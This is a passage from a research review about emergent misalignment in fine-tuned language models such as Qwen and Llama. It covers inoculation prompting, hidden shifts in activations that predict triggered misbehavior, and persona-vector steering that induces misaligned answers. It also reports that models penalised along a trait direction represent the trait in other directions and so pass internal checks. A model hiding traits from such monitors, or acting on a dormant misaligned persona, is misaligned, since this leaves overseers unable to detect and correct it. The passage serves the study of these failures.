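| Misalignment | 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals | 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals | 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Text similarity probably fails to predict capitals because "Do not write in uppercase" is close in subject to the training prompt but means the opposite, while a prompt about a herald can suggest capitals without mentioning them.

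The hidden-state scores had an advantage over the text scores because Kwon and colleagues tried many layers for each trait and model size and kept the one with the highest correlation. They describe the prompts in this search as held out in a figure caption, but don't explain the split in the main text. Choosing the best layer is unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.89 by itself, but it could account for some of the gap between 0.89 and 0.67. The number of prompts is also small. For a single correlation over 18 prompts, the 95% interval around 0.89 would run from about 0.7 to 0.96, and around 0.67 from about 0.3 to 0.9. The gap for capitals is much too large for these problems to explain.

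The capitals result has a different weakness. The chosen layers, 27 of 28 and 47 of 48, are at or next to the end of the network, and the model computes the first token of its answer almost directly from the vector there. A high similarity may therefore mean only that the model is about to write a capitalized word, which is the behavior the score is supposed to predict. The layers chosen for the misalignment result, 16 and 32, are far enough from the output to be more informative.

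More seriously, the correlations use the raw rate of misbehavior under each prompt, without subtracting the original model's rate. In the August experiment, the malicious prompt alone made the original Qwen2.5 14B misaligned 39.7% of the time, so it could also account for much of the 48.1%. Suppose the original model misbehaves 40% of the time under the malicious prompt and the inoculated model 48%, while the rates under "You like to give unusual tips" are 0.1% and 5%. The malicious prompt looks like a far stronger trigger by raw rate, but fine-tuning raised the log-odds of misbehavior by only 0.3 under that prompt, compared with 4.0 under the prompt about tips, which therefore reveals much more of what the model learned.

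The similarity scores need the same correction. The original model may already represent "You give bad advice" and "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in similar ways. If similarities computed in the original model predicted the rates equally well, the result would reflect how Qwen represents prompts in general, not a trait stored by fine-tuning. Model C from the August experiment would be a good test, because fine-tuning causes nearly all the misalignment that a neutral fact brings back in that model.

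Even a perfect correlation would be weak evidence of the size of an uncued shift, because the score compares prompts within one model. A constant shift would change h(q, t) and μ equally, so it might barely affect the ranking of the prompts.

The score could still save testers a lot of work. In the misalignment tests, the researchers sampled 400 answers from each model for every system prompt. Someone who knows the training prompt could instead score thousands of candidate prompts without generating any answers, then sample answers only for the prompts that come closest to the training state. The researchers describe the result as correlational, and they didn't test whether moving the activations towards μ makes the model misbehave.

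### Whether further training brings the trait out

Chen and colleagues, who published the method for persona vectors, found that changes in a model's traits after fine-tuning correlate with how far its activations have moved along the matching vectors. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), projecting the activation at the last prompt token onto a persona vector predicts how strongly the response will express the trait.

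Both findings link a model's activations to its behavior at the same stage of training. A silently shifted model is an exception, since its activations have moved without a change in its answers. We can't predict from this correlation whether such a model will start to show the trait if training continues.

A model with a hidden shift toward a trait may learn that trait faster in later training. In the earlier example of a constant shift, fine-tuning raised the uncued log-odds of the trait from −9 to −6, a change few tests would detect. If later training without the cue adds one unit every ten steps, the shifted model reaches −3, or about 5% trait responses, after 30 steps, while the original model needs 60. A gated model also begins at −9, but it might still learn quickly if later training only has to open the gate. Fast learning would therefore not prove that fine-tuning had shifted the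 log-odds on uncued prompts.

No published experiment seems to have measured silent shifts in cue-trained models and then tested how fast those models acquire the trait without the cue. The closest is in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), where Huang, Chen and Dong fine-tuned Llama, Gemma and Qwen base models on harmful advice for 128 to 1,024 steps, and then on correct advice until their misalignment rate returned to its starting level. When they trained the models on harmful advice again, those with more of the original harmful training became misaligned faster. The same happened when they trained models on safe answers to dangerous requests, or on positive or negative film reviews, and then reversed the training.

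Huang and colleagues explain this with a formula for how training changes the probability P of a misaligned answer. In a simplified form, the new data pushes P up in proportion to

P(1 − P) Σᵢ [m(i) − a(i)] d(i)

Here d(i) is how often token i appears in the training data, and m(i) and a(i) are its probabilities within the model's misaligned and aligned answers. This version assumes that training on one token does not affect the others, and it omits a second term that pulls the model back from its current state. Training on correct advice can return P to its old value without doing the same for m. The model then misbehaves as rarely as before, but its misaligned answers are more like the harmful training data. This makes the sum larger, so P rises faster when training on that data resumes.

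The researchers looked for this kind of hidden change in the output probabilities. In Gemma 2B models whose behavior had returned to baseline, each token of the harmful advice was still more probable than in the original model. Averaged over three runs, the increase was about 18% after 128 steps of harmful training and 20% after 1,024 steps.

Eight times as much harmful training barely increased the trace, which suggests that much of it may be unrelated to harm. The models were compared with the original model, which had seen neither dataset. They had also trained on correct advice, and that alone could make advice in this style more probable. The film reviews show the same pattern. Among models trained on positive reviews and then on negative ones, about 85% of the trace was present after the shortest training. Testing a model given only the second stage of training would show how much of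 the trace comes from subject and style.

The match in behavior was also loose. The researchers counted a model as matched if its misalignment rate on 44 prompts was within 3 percentage points of the starting rate. If the starting rate were 0.1%, a model at 3% would count as matched even though its log-odds of misalignment were 3.4 units higher. A head start like this could explain part of the faster relearning. None of these models had a cue, and the study didn't measure activations. It therefore supports the general idea that a model can keep a trace of reversed training, but not that an uncued shift predicts later behavior.

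Activations during training may be a poor predictor of later behavior. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao and colleagues repeatedly trained models on harmful and then on aligned examples. At first, a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers corrected an artifact in their data, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. The researchers' measure of internal drift rose and fell throughout, whether the models were becoming more or less aligned. Nadaf points out that this measure compares successive checkpoints of the LoRA weights and has no baseline for how much they would vary anyway, so it may be too crude to show a trend.

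One experiment with inoculated models may come closer to testing this, but the published descriptions of it differ. In *Sealing Conditional Misalignment in Inoculation Prompting with Consistency Training*, Gautam and Shah write that they continued training inoculated models on the harmful data with a neutral prompt that named only the subject, expecting misalignment to rise even without a prompt. The accompanying paper, *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026), describes the same variant without mentioning an earlier inoculation stage. Neither compares how fast inoculated and ordinary models become misaligned.

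A proper test would start with several cue-trained models, the original model, and controls trained on harmless answers with the same cue. The experimenter would measure each model's uncued shift along a trait direction and the log-probability it assigns to a fixed set of misaligned answers. The experimenter would then train all the models on the same harmful examples without the cue, preferably about a subject none of them had seen, so that remembering the old answers would not help. Every few steps, the experimenter would measure the log-probability of the misaligned answers again, along with that of harmless answers in the same style.

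Comparing models with the same starting log-probabilities would show whether the size of the internal shift helps predict how fast a model learns. If models with larger shifts no longer learn faster in that comparison, a finer output test would have been enough. A second set of runs should use harmless data, because a developer is more likely to fine-tune a model on ordinary conversations than on more bad advice. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, harmless chat data made misalignment rarer both with and without the cue. That result gives no reason to expect a hidden trait to emerge by itself, but the researchers did not select models for large internal shifts.

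### Whether removing the shift removes the trait

Nadaf found that Qwen2.5-14B did not become misaligned when its activations were kept out of a persona subspace that existed before fine-tuning. In the same paper, Nadaf tested whether adding that subspace produces misalignment and whether removing it after training eliminates the misalignment.

Adding the vector to the original model produced misalignment without any fine-tuning. As Nadaf increased the vector's strength, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and finally 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size had no effect. At the highest of these strengths, the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned model on seven of the eight standard questions.

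These results also show how an internal shift can matter while barely affecting behavior. At the strength that produced 0.3% misaligned answers, Nadaf had already moved the activations in a direction that causes misalignment, but a test with 400 answers would find only about one misaligned answer. Pushing further in the same direction made the misalignment obvious. The early rise of OpenAI's toxic persona latent could be a natural example of this, although nobody has measured whether it is large enough.

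Removing the subspace after training was much less effective. When Nadaf removed it from a misaligned model's activations as the model wrote its answers, misalignment fell by 36% (95% interval 17% to 52%). Removing a random subspace did not help. The model therefore needed the subspace to become misaligned, but could express most of the misalignment without it afterwards. Nadaf notes that the remaining misalignment may use other routes, or that the intervention may be weaker when applied so late.

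In the August experiment, removing a direction taken from the misaligned model itself cut misalignment by about 84%. The two experiments used different questions and procedures, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, the results suggest that a direction taken from the trained model can capture parts of the trait that the original persona subspace misses.

Nadaf also made three attempts to edit the trait out of the weights:

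- One edit tried to remove the model's general tendency to misbehave without removing its ability to portray a bad character. The ability fell at least as much as the tendency.
- Another subtracted the part of the weight change that lay in the persona subspace. This was only 0.3% of the total change, and subtracting it did not reduce misalignment.
- The last edit stopped certain weight matrices from writing into the subspace. Adding the persona direction to the activations then brought misalignment back at the same strength as in the unedited model.

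After the last edit, Nadaf extracted the persona structure from the model again and found about 97% of it inside the subspace that the edit was supposed to have cleared. An inoculation-style prompt also raised the edited model's preference for misaligned answers, although Nadaf tested this at only one setting. All three edits used the same simple method to convert a direction in the activations into a change to the weights, so their failures are closer to one failure than to three independent ones. A better conversion method might still succeed.

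Blocking the subspace in the weights during training also failed. Nadaf prevented the matrices that write to the residual stream from changing along the subspace, and the misalignment rate was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. A layer can still write in an unrestricted direction, and later layers can turn that output into movement along the persona subspace. Restricting each matrix's direct writes does not prevent this, but removing the subspace from the activations does.

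A model trained to pass an internal test can pass it and still have the trait the test is meant to detect. Nadaf cites two such cases. Chen and colleagues penalized movement along a trait direction during fine-tuning, and the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized misalignment latents, and misalignment returned during a second pass through the data. If developers train against a particular reading, a low value is weak evidence that the trait is absent.

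None of these interventions used a cue-trained model, so they don't show whether a hidden shift on uncued prompts contributes to the cued trait. To test this, an experimenter could average the shift over uncued prompts, subtract it from the model's activations on cued prompts, and see whether the trait weakens. For comparison, the experimenter should also try subtracting a random vector of the same length and the average shift of a control model trained on harmless answers. If the trait stayed just as strong after the uncued shift was subtracted, that shift would probably be a by-product of training that doesn't contribute to the trait.

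Nadaf's main measure of misalignment would be useful here. For each question, it takes two prewritten answers of similar length, one misaligned and one aligned, and subtracts the log-probability of the aligned answer from that of the misaligned one. Because the model does not have to write anything, this measure might also work for the August experiment's test for a dormant trait, which failed when the answers became incoherent.

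### Whether repairing the behavior repairs the inside

One remedy, consistency training, teaches a model to answer the same way with and without some addition to the prompt. Gautam and colleagues used it on inoculated versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B. They collected about 200 answers from each model without its training prompt, then fine-tuned the model to give those same answers when the training prompt came before the questions.

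In models trained with bad advice about extreme sports, the repair lowered the misalignment rate under the training prompt from between 28.9% and 40.4% to nearly zero. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead reduced it only partly. The repair also worked on paraphrases of the training prompt and on indirect requests, such as a prompt telling the model that it is a sports professional talking to a friend. None of these then produced misaligned answers more than 3% of the time in the sports models. But the main test used only five answers to each of eight questions, so even a score of zero for a single model would be consistent with a true rate of about 7%.

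The prompt most resistant to the remedy was "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which still produced misaligned answers 11% to 17% of the time. In a discussion of the results, Gautam and Shah added that the original models, which had never seen any harmful data, averaged 60.1% under this prompt. The repaired models did much better than this, so the remedy must have done more than undo the effects of inoculation. It may have taught the models to pay less attention to system prompts. One commenter worried about this, and the reply accepted that the models might now ignore instructions to give harmful advice.

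The researchers tested the repaired inoculated models only on their behavior. The paper's internal analysis covers a different model and problem, Gemma 3 4B after consistency training against sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's wrong answer. Training on outputs moved the activations in a different direction from three methods that train the model's internal states to match. Undoing the shift at any one of several middle layers removed nearly all of its effect on the answers. The correction for sycophancy therefore passes through the middle of the network, but this doesn't show what happens to misalignment in an inoculated model.

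The behavior may have been repaired because the cue no longer activates the trait, or because the cue still activates it but later layers cancel the result. A single projection may not distinguish these cases, since it could not distinguish models B and C in the August experiment. A better check would compare each repaired model with a harmless control under the same prompt, then measure how much harmful training it takes to restore the cue's effect. If later layers only cancel the trait, it should return faster than in a model that never learned it.

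Consistency training also doesn't push the model to undo a silent shift that is already present without the cue, because it uses the model's uncued answers as the targets for cued prompts. Training on internal states would have the same problem, since the targets would be the inoculated model's own uncued activations, including any shift they contain. Removing the shift would require targets from the original model or a harmless control.
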